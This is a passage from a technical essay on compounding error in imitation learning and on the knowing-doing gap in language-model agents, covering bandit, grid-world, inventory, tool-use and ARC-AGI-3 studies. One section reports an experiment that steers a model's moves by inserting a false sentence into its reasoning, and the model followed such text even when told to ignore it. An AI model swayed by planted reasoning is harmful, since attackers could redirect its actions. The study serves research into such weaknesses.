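The bound doesn't include the length of the task. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of $R$. If the agent earns a single point for finishing, then $R = 1$ and it loses at most 0.014 points on average, whether the task takes 100 steps or 100,000. If it can earn a point on every step, then $R = T$ and the limit grows linearly with the number of steps, from 1.4 points over 100 steps to 14 over 1,000.

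The proof counts disagreements per attempt instead of per step. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the expert face the same situations, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. An attempt loses at most $R$ if they disagree and nothing otherwise. Training with the log-loss on complete demonstrations directly limits the chance of any disagreement in an attempt, and this limit doesn't depend on $T$.

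The older analysis combined two worst cases that can't occur together here. If mistakes are spread thinly, each one can ruin a different attempt, but the error rate per step must fall as the task gets longer because few attempts contain a mistake. If mistakes are concentrated in the same attempts, the error rate per step can stay higher, but only a few attempts are affected.

Foster and colleagues need several conditions for this result:

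- The expert must be deterministic. If the expert sometimes acts at random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$.
- One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly. Otherwise the length of the task can matter again, depending on how one measures the mismatch.
- The learner must use the same parameters at every step. With a separate policy for each step, the number of candidates grows with $T$, and so does the bound.

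Language models meet the last condition, but it's unclear whether they meet the first two. The people who wrote their training text didn't follow a deterministic rule, and no network reproduces those people exactly. The theorem therefore shows that generating one token after another doesn't inevitably compound errors, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular agent avoids the problem.

In their experiments, Foster and colleagues used a neural network as the expert and trained an imitator with the same architecture, so that the imitator could match the expert. They varied the length of two tasks from 50 to 500 steps. In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, the gap between imitator and expert barely changed with length. In the Atari game Beamrider, the gap shrank somewhat as the task got longer, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data.

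The researchers also tested text by having a small transformer complete strings of brackets in the correct order. Here the shortfall did grow with length, which they attribute to the task itself becoming harder. The expert network's weights also grew in a way that suggests a more complex policy. Still, this test was the closest to language modelling, and it supported the theory less clearly than walking or Atari did.

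### Why continuous actions are different

An agent choosing among four moves can match the expert's move exactly, but an agent choosing a steering angle almost never can. If the expert turns the wheel 12.304 degrees, the imitator might turn it 12.301. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner with $n$ samples gets within about $1/n$ of the expert's action but has no chance of matching it exactly. Foster and colleagues' argument about the first disagreement doesn't help here, because the learner disagrees with the expert on the first step of every attempt. The outcome depends instead on whether small differences die out or grow.

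In a stable system they die out. If two marbles start at different points in a bowl, both end up at the bottom. The exact condition is that when two copies of the system start in states $x_1$ and $x_1'$ and receive the same actions, the distance between them shrinks exponentially:

$$\|x_{t+1} - x_{t+1}'\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - x_1'\|, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

The full definition adds that differences between the actions must also have fading effects. This is a very strong form of stability, and imitation ought to be safe under it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it isn't. They construct a family of tasks that are stable both when left alone and under the expert's control, with an expert that is smooth and deterministic. A learner can match the expert's actions on the expert's own route with an error $\epsilon_n$ that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Yet for any simple learner there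 is a task in the family where its expected extra cost is at least

$$C_2\,\min\Big\{1.05^{\,T}\,\epsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}$$

where $C_2$ is a constant. A learner is simple if its policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds no randomness beyond noise that is the same in every state. $L$ and $M$ limit how steep the policy can be and how sharply it can bend.

An error that grows by 5% a step doubles about every 14 steps. It is 131 times as large after 100 steps and would be 17,000 times as large after 200 if it hadn't reached the limit on the right. The bound holds however the learner uses the recordings, so it covers offline RL as well as behaviour cloning. Offline RL learns from recorded actions and a known reward, without trying out any actions itself.

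This is a formal reason why success with tokens need not carry over to motor control. A model that predicts text and a model that predicts joint movements may both have low error on recorded data, but theorems like Foster and colleagues' apply only to the text model, where they show that low error leads to good performance.

### Two systems that look the same

The proof relies on two systems that produce the same demonstrations. In the simplest version, the state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. Near the resting point, the demonstrations contain movement only in $y$, while $x$ stays at zero. Both systems and their experts behave identically there. They differ only when $x$ is not zero.

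Let $a$ be the strength of the learner's reaction to a deviation in $x$. With the values that Simchowitz and colleagues used in their simulation, a learner that copies the expert's behaviour in $y$ faces one of these two rules:

$$\text{system 1:}\;\; x_{t+1} = (1.125 + a)\,x_t \qquad\qquad \text{system 2:}\;\; x_{t+1} = (-0.969 + a)\,x_t$$

For a deviation to shrink, the number in brackets must lie between −1 and 1. This requires $a$ to be between −2.125 and −0.125 in system 1, and between −0.031 and 1.969 in system 2. The ranges don't overlap, so no single reaction works in both systems. The best compromise, −0.078, makes deviations grow by 4.7% a step in both. The expert in system 1 reacts with −1.125, which removes a deviation in one step there but would more than double it every step in system 2.

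System 1 is stable when nobody controls it, even though it multiplies $x$ by 1.125. A deviation in $x$ shifts $y$, and $y$ then pulls $x$ back. The expert's reaction to $y$ happens to cancel that pull, and a learner that copies the expert cancels it too.

The full construction also needs something to move $x$ away from zero. Half of the attempts start in another region, where the right action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only estimate, and its small error there becomes the first deviation. The learner could keep this deviation from growing by not copying the expert in $y$, but its loss would then be at least comparable to the limit in the bound.

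Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a four-dimensional version of the first system. They trained small networks on 8,192 demonstrations and let them act for up to 32 steps from 80 starting points. Under ordinary behaviour cloning, the deviation in $x$ grew over time. It also grew during training, even as the network's error on held-out demonstrations fell, so a developer relying on that error would have thought the policy was improving. Random actions caused larger deviations at first, but these didn't accumulate, and by the end they were smaller than those of the learned policies. However, the test measured only drift in one direction, and random actions would be useless for any real task.

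The researchers designed this system to be difficult, so the simulation confirms that the effect can occur but not that it is common. In the walking task, Walker2d, each action is six continuous numbers, yet Foster and colleagues' imitators did about as well over 500 steps as over 50, which is evidence that the effect isn't universal.

### Ways around the lower bound

Each restriction on the simple learner matters. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, a deviation is multiplied by a known number $r > 1$, but the learner doesn't know whether the sign is positive or negative:

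$$x_{t+1} = \pm r\,x_t + u_t$$

A learner with a memory can take one action, work out the sign from the result and cancel the deviation on its next step. This exception matters for language-model agents because their prompts normally include their earlier actions and results.

A learner without a memory can toss a coin to choose between $u_t = r x_t$ and $u_t = -r x_t$. This removes the deviation half the time and otherwise multiplies it by $2r$. After ten steps the chance that any deviation is left is about one in a thousand, though what is left may be very large. This method needs randomness that depends on the state, and the lower bound covers only simple learners whose randomness doesn't. Diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action in much the same way as flow matching, can have this kind of randomness. Developers usually justify them on the grounds that experts often have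 several ways to do a task. In the simulation, a diffusion policy also beat ordinary behaviour cloning when the expert had only one way to do the task. That result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the trained policy was doing anything like tossing a coin.

Another way to limit error growth is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them out without checking the state in between. Diffusion policies that acted in chunks of four or eight did better still in the simulation, and their error didn't grow exponentially. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth if the system is stable when left alone. During a chunk, the policy can't make a deviation worse by reacting to it, so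 the system's natural stability shrinks the deviation. Robot arms often meet this condition because a fast low-level controller moves the hand to whatever position the policy outputs.

Chunking isn't enough if the system is unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in unstable systems with enough dimensions, the error of any learner that has only the expert's recordings can double at every step, even if the learner has a memory and acts at random. But ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's demonstrations cover a range of states around the usual route.

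Zhang and colleagues get such data by adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the recordings include the expert correcting the resulting deviations. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require the expert to respond to the learner's attempts. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, adding enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than adding noise because its early learners performed poorly.

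Errors can still grow when movements are turned into tokens, because rounding to the nearest bin is itself a small error. In a system where errors grow by 5% a step, a rounding error of 0.2 mm would reach 2 cm after about 94 steps. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that, under assumptions about the stability of the system and the smoothness of the policy, the loss grows at most with the square of the task's length rather than exponentially, even with rounding. The analysis favours plain bins over learned codes, especially for a deterministic expert. A robot policy that outputs tokens can therefore use the same training loss as a text model and still be more affected by the length of the task.

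Both lower bounds from Simchowitz and colleagues apply only to learners that can't try out their actions. In the two-system example, one small push in $x$ would reveal which system the learner was in. An agent trained by RL makes such pushes all the time, so the bounds don't limit what it can learn. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open how much RL after imitation helps with continuous actions.

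## Knowing the right action and taking another

Compounding error begins when an agent doesn't know exactly what the expert would do. But an agent can also work out the right action, write it down and then take a different one. For example, one agent wrote that it should divide a ticket price by 0.1, then answered as if it had divided by 0.2. More information won't close this knowing-doing gap, because the agent already knows the right action.

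In research on language-model agents, the term "knowing-doing gap" goes back to tests on games in 2024. Paglieri and colleagues built BALROG, a benchmark of games, and Ruoss and colleagues tested models on noughts and crosses and other games. According to *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), both groups attributed the models' poor play to this gap. The models could describe a task or the consequences of their own behaviour, but they didn't turn this knowledge into good moves.

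*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a forum post about models of early 2025, describes a test in which several models were given a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares and asked for the smallest number of moves that would rearrange them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a solution in which pieces vanished and reappeared. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, although an online solver found a solution in 15. When Claude was instead asked how to solve such puzzles in general before seeing the pieces, it named a suitable algorithm, and once it received the actual puzzle, it wrote and ran code that found the 15-move solution. It had evidently known a good method all along but didn't use it until the general question prompted it to.

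To measure how often a model knows the right action but takes another, researchers need more than a few conversations. They need a task in which the right action follows from something the model can write down.

### A room full of buttons

Schmied and colleagues tested models on a version of the multi-armed bandit problem. The prompt describes a room with 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around a fixed average, which the model has to discover. The model gets 50 presses and sees a list of all its earlier presses and rewards. To do well, it must balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better.

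A standard rule for such tasks, the upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. In the training examples that Schmied and colleagues wrote, the score of button $a$ is

$$\mathrm{UCB}(a) = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is its average reward so far and $N_a$ is the number of presses. A button with no presses has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any. One of the examples has these scores after ten presses:

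| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 1.13 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| Green | 4 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| Yellow | 1 | −1.03 | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| Orange | 1 | −1.20 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Blue | 1 | −1.91 | 1.00 | −0.91 |

The rule selects red next. Red also has the highest average here, but the bonus can outweigh the averages. If green averaged 0.6 after nine presses and red averaged 0.2 after one, green would score 0.93 and red 1.2, so the rule would still select red.

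To test for a knowing-doing gap, the researchers told Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and then act on them. It played 64 games of 50 button presses each. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest score in its own calculation also had the highest true score, so small arithmetic errors didn't matter.

The reasoning was correct 87% of the time. But after correct reasoning, the model pressed the highest-scoring button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made what the researchers call a greedy choice, pressing the best button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this figure at 64%.)

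By this definition, a greedy choice can be wrong only when the right button is one the model has never pressed. Greedy choices make up about three-quarters of the wrong presses that follow correct reasoning, so most of the measured gap is a failure to try new buttons. The failure to sample at random can't explain this gap, because UCB doesn't require random choices.

Other results fit this reading. In ordinary play with ten buttons, Gemma 2 27B tried about 65% of them and rarely tried a new one after the first ten presses. When the researchers' software made it try every button once at the start, it performed nearly as well as UCB, so it could use the rewards well once it had them. It also explored more when the buttons were labelled with numbers instead of colours, trying almost 90% of them without this help.

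### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then used RL to train two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models wrote their own reasoning before each press, and the rewards shaped both the reasoning and the presses. A model lost five points for an answer with no valid button.

Both models improved with training. With ten buttons, the share that the 2-billion-parameter model tried fell at first, then rose to about 12 percentage points above where it started. A one-point bonus during training for each new button raised the share from about 50% to 70%, which suggests that ordinary rewards don't encourage enough exploration.

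RL also reduced a tendency to repeat whichever button appeared most often in the history. Before training, the small model did this up to 96% of the time when the researchers filled the history with repeats of one button, even though another had given higher rewards. This resembles latching in imitators. Training cut the rate from 70% to 35% with at most ten repeats, but the rate stayed high with many more. Gemma 2 27B repeated the most frequent button only 14% of the time without training, so this fault shrinks with model size, while the reluctance to explore is more persistent.

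In noughts and crosses, the small model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75 after training, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as −1. When the prompt didn't list the legal moves, the trained model reached only 0.45.

The researchers conclude that RL narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap on the largest model but trained the two smaller ones. The trained models played better and explored more, as expected if the gap had narrowed, but these changes could also come from new habits that don't depend on correct reasoning.

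The researchers trained the small model to imitate UCB using 32,000 games that UCB had played. The model came close to UCB's performance whether the games included the score calculations or only the button presses. But written reasoning was important for RL. Without it, the RL-trained model did barely better than the untrained model that could reason.

### Dividing the loss between belief and action

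Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to current agents. Studies of newer models have used other tasks, and most of these make it harder than the button task does to tell why an agent failed. An agent that walks into a wall may be wrong about where it is, may prefer the wrong destination, or may have chosen a move that fits neither its beliefs nor its preferences.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, divide the loss from a bad action into two parts. Let $q(s)$ be the probability the agent gives to being in state $s$, and let $V(s,a)$ be the value it places on the result of taking action $a$ there. If it takes action $a$, the two parts are

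$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[V(s,a')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[V(s,a)\big]$$

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[\max_{a'} V(s,a')\big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[V(s,a')\big]$$

$R$ is the value the agent loses by acting against its own beliefs, measured as the difference in value between the best action given those beliefs and the action it took. $I$ is the value it loses by not knowing its state, measured as the difference between what it could get by learning the true state before acting and what it could get from the best choice under uncertainty. The agent's expected regret is $R + I$.

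Suppose that an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it is in corridor A and a 40% chance that it is in corridor B:

| Move | Value in A | Value in B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 4 |

If the agent moves right, $R = 6 - 4 = 2$. If it knew which corridor it was in, it could always get 10, so $I = 10 - 6 = 4$. Moving up would reduce $R$ to zero but leave $I$ at 4, because $I$ depends on the agent's beliefs and values, not its action. Better instructions about how to act might reduce $R$, but reducing $I$ requires better information.

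Okcu and colleagues applied this to GPT-OSS-20B, which had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. The prompt included the whole grid as text and whether the model held the key, but none of the model's earlier moves.

Neither beliefs nor values are directly visible, so the researchers had to estimate both. For beliefs, they trained probes, small classifiers that read facts such as the agent's position from the model's internal activity. For values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to the values that would best explain them. Their version assumes that an agent is more likely to take an action if it places more value on the square it leads to:

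$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{V(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{V(s,a')}}$$

They compared actions that the model gave straight away with those it gave after reasoning. The averages over all 3,194 decisions, and over the 762 decisions in states that the probes had not met in training, were:

| Part of the loss | All, before reasoning | All, after reasoning | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
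| Acting against beliefs ($R$) | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Not knowing the state ($I$) | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

Reasoning made the model's actions fit its estimated beliefs better, but those beliefs became less certain. On new states, the two changes nearly cancelled out.

The rise in $I$ is odd because the grid was in the prompt the whole time, and it may reflect the probes more than the model. On new states, the probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The researchers took the later readings from the last three tokens of reasoning, where the model's activity may reflect the chosen move more than the agent's position. When the researchers asked the model about walls in 15 of the states, it was right about every direction, while the probes made mistakes.

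The inferred values are even less reliable. Those fitted after reasoning correctly predicted 45.2% of the model's actions in new states. Those fitted before reasoning predicted 29.2%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. If the values are wrong, a sensible move can be counted as going against the agent's own preferences, which increases $R$. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two sets may not be on the same scale. The drop in $R$ supports the idea that reasoning helps models act on what they know, but its exact size is not very reliable.

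### Giving the model someone else's reasoning

Okcu and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on these estimates. They took the prompt from one decision and attached part of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different move. The grid in the prompt supported one move, while the borrowed reasoning led towards another. They then made the model answer immediately.

Across 396 such pairs, the model usually followed the borrowed reasoning. It gave the move from that reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning was included. The move it had originally made from the same grid received only 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to ignore the mismatched reasoning changed its answer in 5.8% of cases.

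The researchers could change the model's move by inserting one sentence into its reasoning. The sentence claimed that a second check of the grid showed the model's second-choice move to be correct. The model switched to that move every time when it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed its preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

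So the written reasoning strongly affects what this model does, even when it conflicts with the grid the model is shown. In the button test, by contrast, Gemma often acted against its own correct calculation. This may be because the inserted sentence named a move outright, whereas Gemma had to turn a table of scores into a button press. The two tests also used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

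The model sometimes also changed to a worse move without making any mistake about the grid. Okcu and colleagues tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned, and repeatedly asked it six factual questions about the key, the door and the surrounding walls. Its preference changed from a best move to a worse one in 161 cases, and in 66 of those it answered all six questions correctly both before and after the change. Because the questions covered only local facts, a model could answer them all correctly and still fail to plan the shortest route.

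### Running an importing business

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) looked for a similar divide in stronger models and a longer task. They had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The agent can't directly see six changing conditions: demand, supplier reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each week, it reads a dashboard of imperfect signs, such as how long ships are waiting to dock. It then places an order and explains in writing what it thinks is happening. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and each missed sale costs $20.

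To find out whether an agent has used its information well, one needs to know what a good player could have done with the same information. Some earlier benchmarks used reference players that could see hidden facts, so an agent could fall short of them simply by knowing less. Deb and Krishnan's reference player reads the same dashboard as the agent. It keeps a probability $b(x)$ for each possible state $x$ of each hidden condition, and updates it every week from the new sign $y_t$:

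$$b_t(x) \propto Q(y_t \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(x \mid x')\, b_{t-1}(x')$$

$P$ is the chance that one state follows another, and $Q$ is the chance of seeing a given sign in a given state. The player simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action from a short list. The player still has an advantage over the agents because it knows the true values of $P$ and $Q$, while the agents get only a description in words.

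A much simpler player ignores all the signs and just orders enough each week to bring its stock, including units on the way, up to a fixed level. Deb and Krishnan used the costs of both players to score each agent:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{reference}}}$$

An agent that does as well as the simple player scores 0, and one that matches the reference player scores 1. In one run, the simple player spent $9,101, the reference player averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Claude therefore scored $562/2169 \approx 0.26$. These are the results from 50 runs for each model:

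| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the simple player |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models noticed most of the problems, usually in the week they began, yet two of them did worse on average than a player that noticed nothing. The two weaker models were even slightly faster at naming the problems they noticed. Differences in noticing can't explain the wide spread in costs. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly in what they do after a correct diagnosis.

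In one run, Claude recognised that the port was congested, saw that 104 units were already in transit, and argued that another order would only add to an oversized pipeline. But those units were stuck behind the congestion, and Claude ended the run with four weeks of empty shelves. The reference player kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port had cleared. An agent can recognise congestion without knowing how much to order. Claude's decision followed from its explanation, so the mistake was in its understanding of what to do. This isn't quite a knowing-doing gap, in which Claude would have explained why it should keep ordering and then stopped anyway.

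DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake when the canal closed for two weeks. It ordered 80 more units, although weekly demand was about 20 and 117 units were already on the way. It also paid for air freight. The cost of storing the extra stock continued after the canal reopened.

In 63% of the runs with serious quality problems, GPT-5.4 never ordered an inspection, even though it named those problems in its explanations. This looks more like a case of knowing the right action and not taking it, but inspections may not have been worth the money. Each costs $40, reworking a defective unit costs $15, and about 6% of units are defective at the worst quality level. Not counting sales lost to defects, an inspection would therefore pay for itself only on batches of about 45 units or more.

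Deb and Krishnan also found that the agents ran short of stock in 24–34% of the weeks when they had correctly named a problem, depending on the model. The agents ran short less often (11–19%) in weeks when they had missed a problem entirely, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier. The skill scores are therefore better evidence than the shortages, though each score comes from a single run per model in each of the 50 simulated worlds.

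### Asking which tools a task needs

Asking a model about the action itself, not just the situation, gives better evidence of a real knowing-doing gap. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Knowing to Acting*, using 1,076 tasks in which a model must decide whether to use outside tools. If a user asks for the capital of France and today's weather there, the model should answer the first part from memory and look up only the second.

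The researchers gave each task to a model in two ways. In the knowing test, the model couldn't act and had to list the tools that the task required. In the acting test, it carried out the task and software recorded the tools it used. They scored both against the same correct set of tools. For Qwen3-235B on the 310 tasks that can't be done without tools, the results in per cent were:

| Knowing test | Acting test | Standard version | Reasoning version |
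|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 53.2 | 92.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 43.9 | 4.3 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Li and colleagues take the share of tasks where a model knew the right action but did not take it, and subtract the share where it took the right action without knowing it was right. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version and 1.96 for the reasoning version. The standard version nearly always knew which tools it needed but often failed to use them properly, a problem the reasoning version seldom had.

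The comparison is between two separately trained versions of the model, so the improvement may not come only from reasoning before acting. Reasoning isn't a guarantee either. DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, had a gap of 44.5 points on the same kind of task. The gaps also look very different on the other kinds:

| Model | All parts need tools | Only some parts need tools | No tools needed |
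|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, standard | 42.6 | −4.4 | −37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 2.0 | −9.2 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 10.0 | −6.0 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 3.9 | −13.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 18.4 | 0.0 | −22.1 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 | 72.6 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1 | 56.0 | 35.4 |

A model can have a small gap between identifying the right action and taking it because it does badly at both. GPT-4o has a gap of zero on the mixed tasks because it was wrong in both tests 89.4% of the time, and the few remaining mismatches cancelled out. GPT-5 has a large gap there partly because it was much better at identifying the right tools. Getting better at this can widen the gap because it gives a model more correct answers that it can fail to act on.

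A model can be marked wrong in the acting test and still complete the task. On mixed tasks, GPT-5.5 used exactly the right tools only about 15% of the time but completed 84.8% of the tasks. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly said that no tools were needed in about 45% of the tasks that needed none. It then used tools in nearly all of those, and succeeded at 96.2% of the whole set. When a model looks up a fact it already knows, it wastes time and money, but the lookup can also be a reasonable way to check.

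Another difficulty is that the two tests use different prompts. A model may judge a tool unnecessary when asked for a list, then judge it useful when it can call the tool. The two judgements would be inconsistent, but the model would not have failed to act on either of them. In Gemma's button test, by contrast, the calculation and the press were part of the same answer.

### Whether a correct sentence is knowledge

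All of these studies rely at least partly on what a model writes to judge what it knows. A sceptic could say that Gemma wrote a correct UCB calculation only because its training data contains many similar ones, and that the model might not connect the highest score with the button it should press. If so, Gemma didn't ignore any knowledge, because it had only a familiar pattern of text.

Probes give a partial answer, since they look for information inside the model without relying on what it writes. Before GPT-OSS-20B started reasoning, Okcu and colleagues could use probes to determine whether it had the key and whether the door was open in every new state they tested. In one of two 2026 probing studies that Deb and Krishnan cite, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu found that models playing strategic games often had accurate internal beliefs about their opponents, but these beliefs were only weakly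 linked to what the models wrote and how they played. In the other, Cheng and colleagues could read both the belief that a tool was needed and the decision to use it from the model's internal activity, and the two grew further apart in the later layers. These findings make it harder to argue that models' correct statements never reflect internal knowledge.

Information can be readable from a model's internal activity without controlling what the model does. Okcu and colleagues could predict from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity how decided it was about its next move, so they tried editing that activity to change the move. A targeted edit produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random edit of the same size. Replacing the whole internal state across the last 12 tokens with the state from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. The researchers caution that other edits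 might work better.

In a separate four-room maze, they also used the same internal activity to predict either the model's actual moves or the best possible ones. Accuracy was 45.4% for the actual moves and 96.0% for the best ones. This gap seems to show that the model knows the best moves without making them, but the best moves are also easier to predict because they all follow from one ranking of squares by distance to the goal. An erratic agent's moves don't follow any single ranking. The method could therefore have learned a good ranking from the correct answers, whether or not the model had one.

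A model's behavior in slightly different circumstances is better evidence. Claude used its algorithm for the sliding puzzle after someone asked about the general method, and this is hard to explain if it could only recite the algorithm. In three cases, GPT-OSS-20B walked into a wall even though it could correctly say that the way was blocked. This is weaker evidence because the researchers asked about the wall in a separate query, and the question may have led the model to work out something it hadn't considered when it moved.

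Gemma's results fall in between. It chose well among buttons it had tried, so rewards must have had some influence on which button it pressed. That influence failed mainly when the best choice was a button it had never pressed. In those cases the sceptic has a point, since the correct calculation was the only sign that the model knew it should explore.

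## Games without instructions

In the button test, the prompt told Gemma that every button gave a reward, so it only had to find the best one. The games in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, come with no such explanation. The player sees a coloured grid and a few unlabelled controls, and has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The designers also tried to make each game unlike any that came before. The best language models scored below 1% in March, but several scored above 97% by November. The changes between those dates help show whether the early failures came from the lack of words, the novelty or something else.

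### The grid and the controls

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. Each is played on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The controls can include up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A language model receives each board as text. Its prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest covers only how to reply.

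The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of recognisable things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green meaning "go". They kept a few ideas that people understand without being taught: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have symmetries and insides, that things fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This test compares the games only with each other, not with existing video games.

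The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels require players to combine what they learned earlier. Random play can sometimes win a first level, as it does once in 355 attempts in the game code-named ls20. For levels in general, the designers aimed to keep random play below one win in 10,000 attempts.

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

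Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different rules.

### Scoring by number of actions

An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human. If $h_\ell$ is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who finished level $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ is the agent's number, the agent's score for that level is

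$$S_\ell = \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2$$

An unfinished level scores zero, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human figure. Later levels count for more, so the score for a game is

$$E = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, S_\ell}{\sum_\ell \ell}$$

Suppose that a game has five levels and that people need 10, 20 and 30 actions for the first three. An agent finishes those levels in 10, 40 and 60 actions, then gets stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, so

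$$E = \frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.25}{1+2+3+4+5} = \frac{2.25}{15} = 15\%$$

The agent finished three of the five levels but scored only 15%. An agent that completes no level beyond the first can score at most 1/15, or 6.7%.

Across 55 such games, winning the first level of one game at human speed adds about 0.12 percentage points to the total score. The highest score at the March launch, 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, equals about four such wins. Small differences between scores in this range are therefore very weak evidence of which model is better.

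### Three ways to misread a game

The scores also don't show why the models failed, but replays give some idea. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported on 160 replays of public games played by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

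In the most common failure, the agent identified what an action did but didn't build a working model of the game. In cd82, the player has to turn a container of paint and dip it to copy a target picture. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container, and by step 6 that another poured or dipped the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored zero.

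Models also mistook unfamiliar games for known ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. In other replays, models mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. Knowledge from training made their play worse in these cases, because a slight visual resemblance was enough for a model to adopt a whole theory of how the game worked and then waste actions testing things the game didn't allow.

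The third failure occurred in ka59, where Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus kept its theory about clicks, which turned into a theory that clicking on a target would fill it, and never recovered. Its first-level win gave it a score of 2.04% for the game. Like the small model that solved a Sokoban board while describing it wrongly, Opus got a reward that seemed to confirm a mistake.

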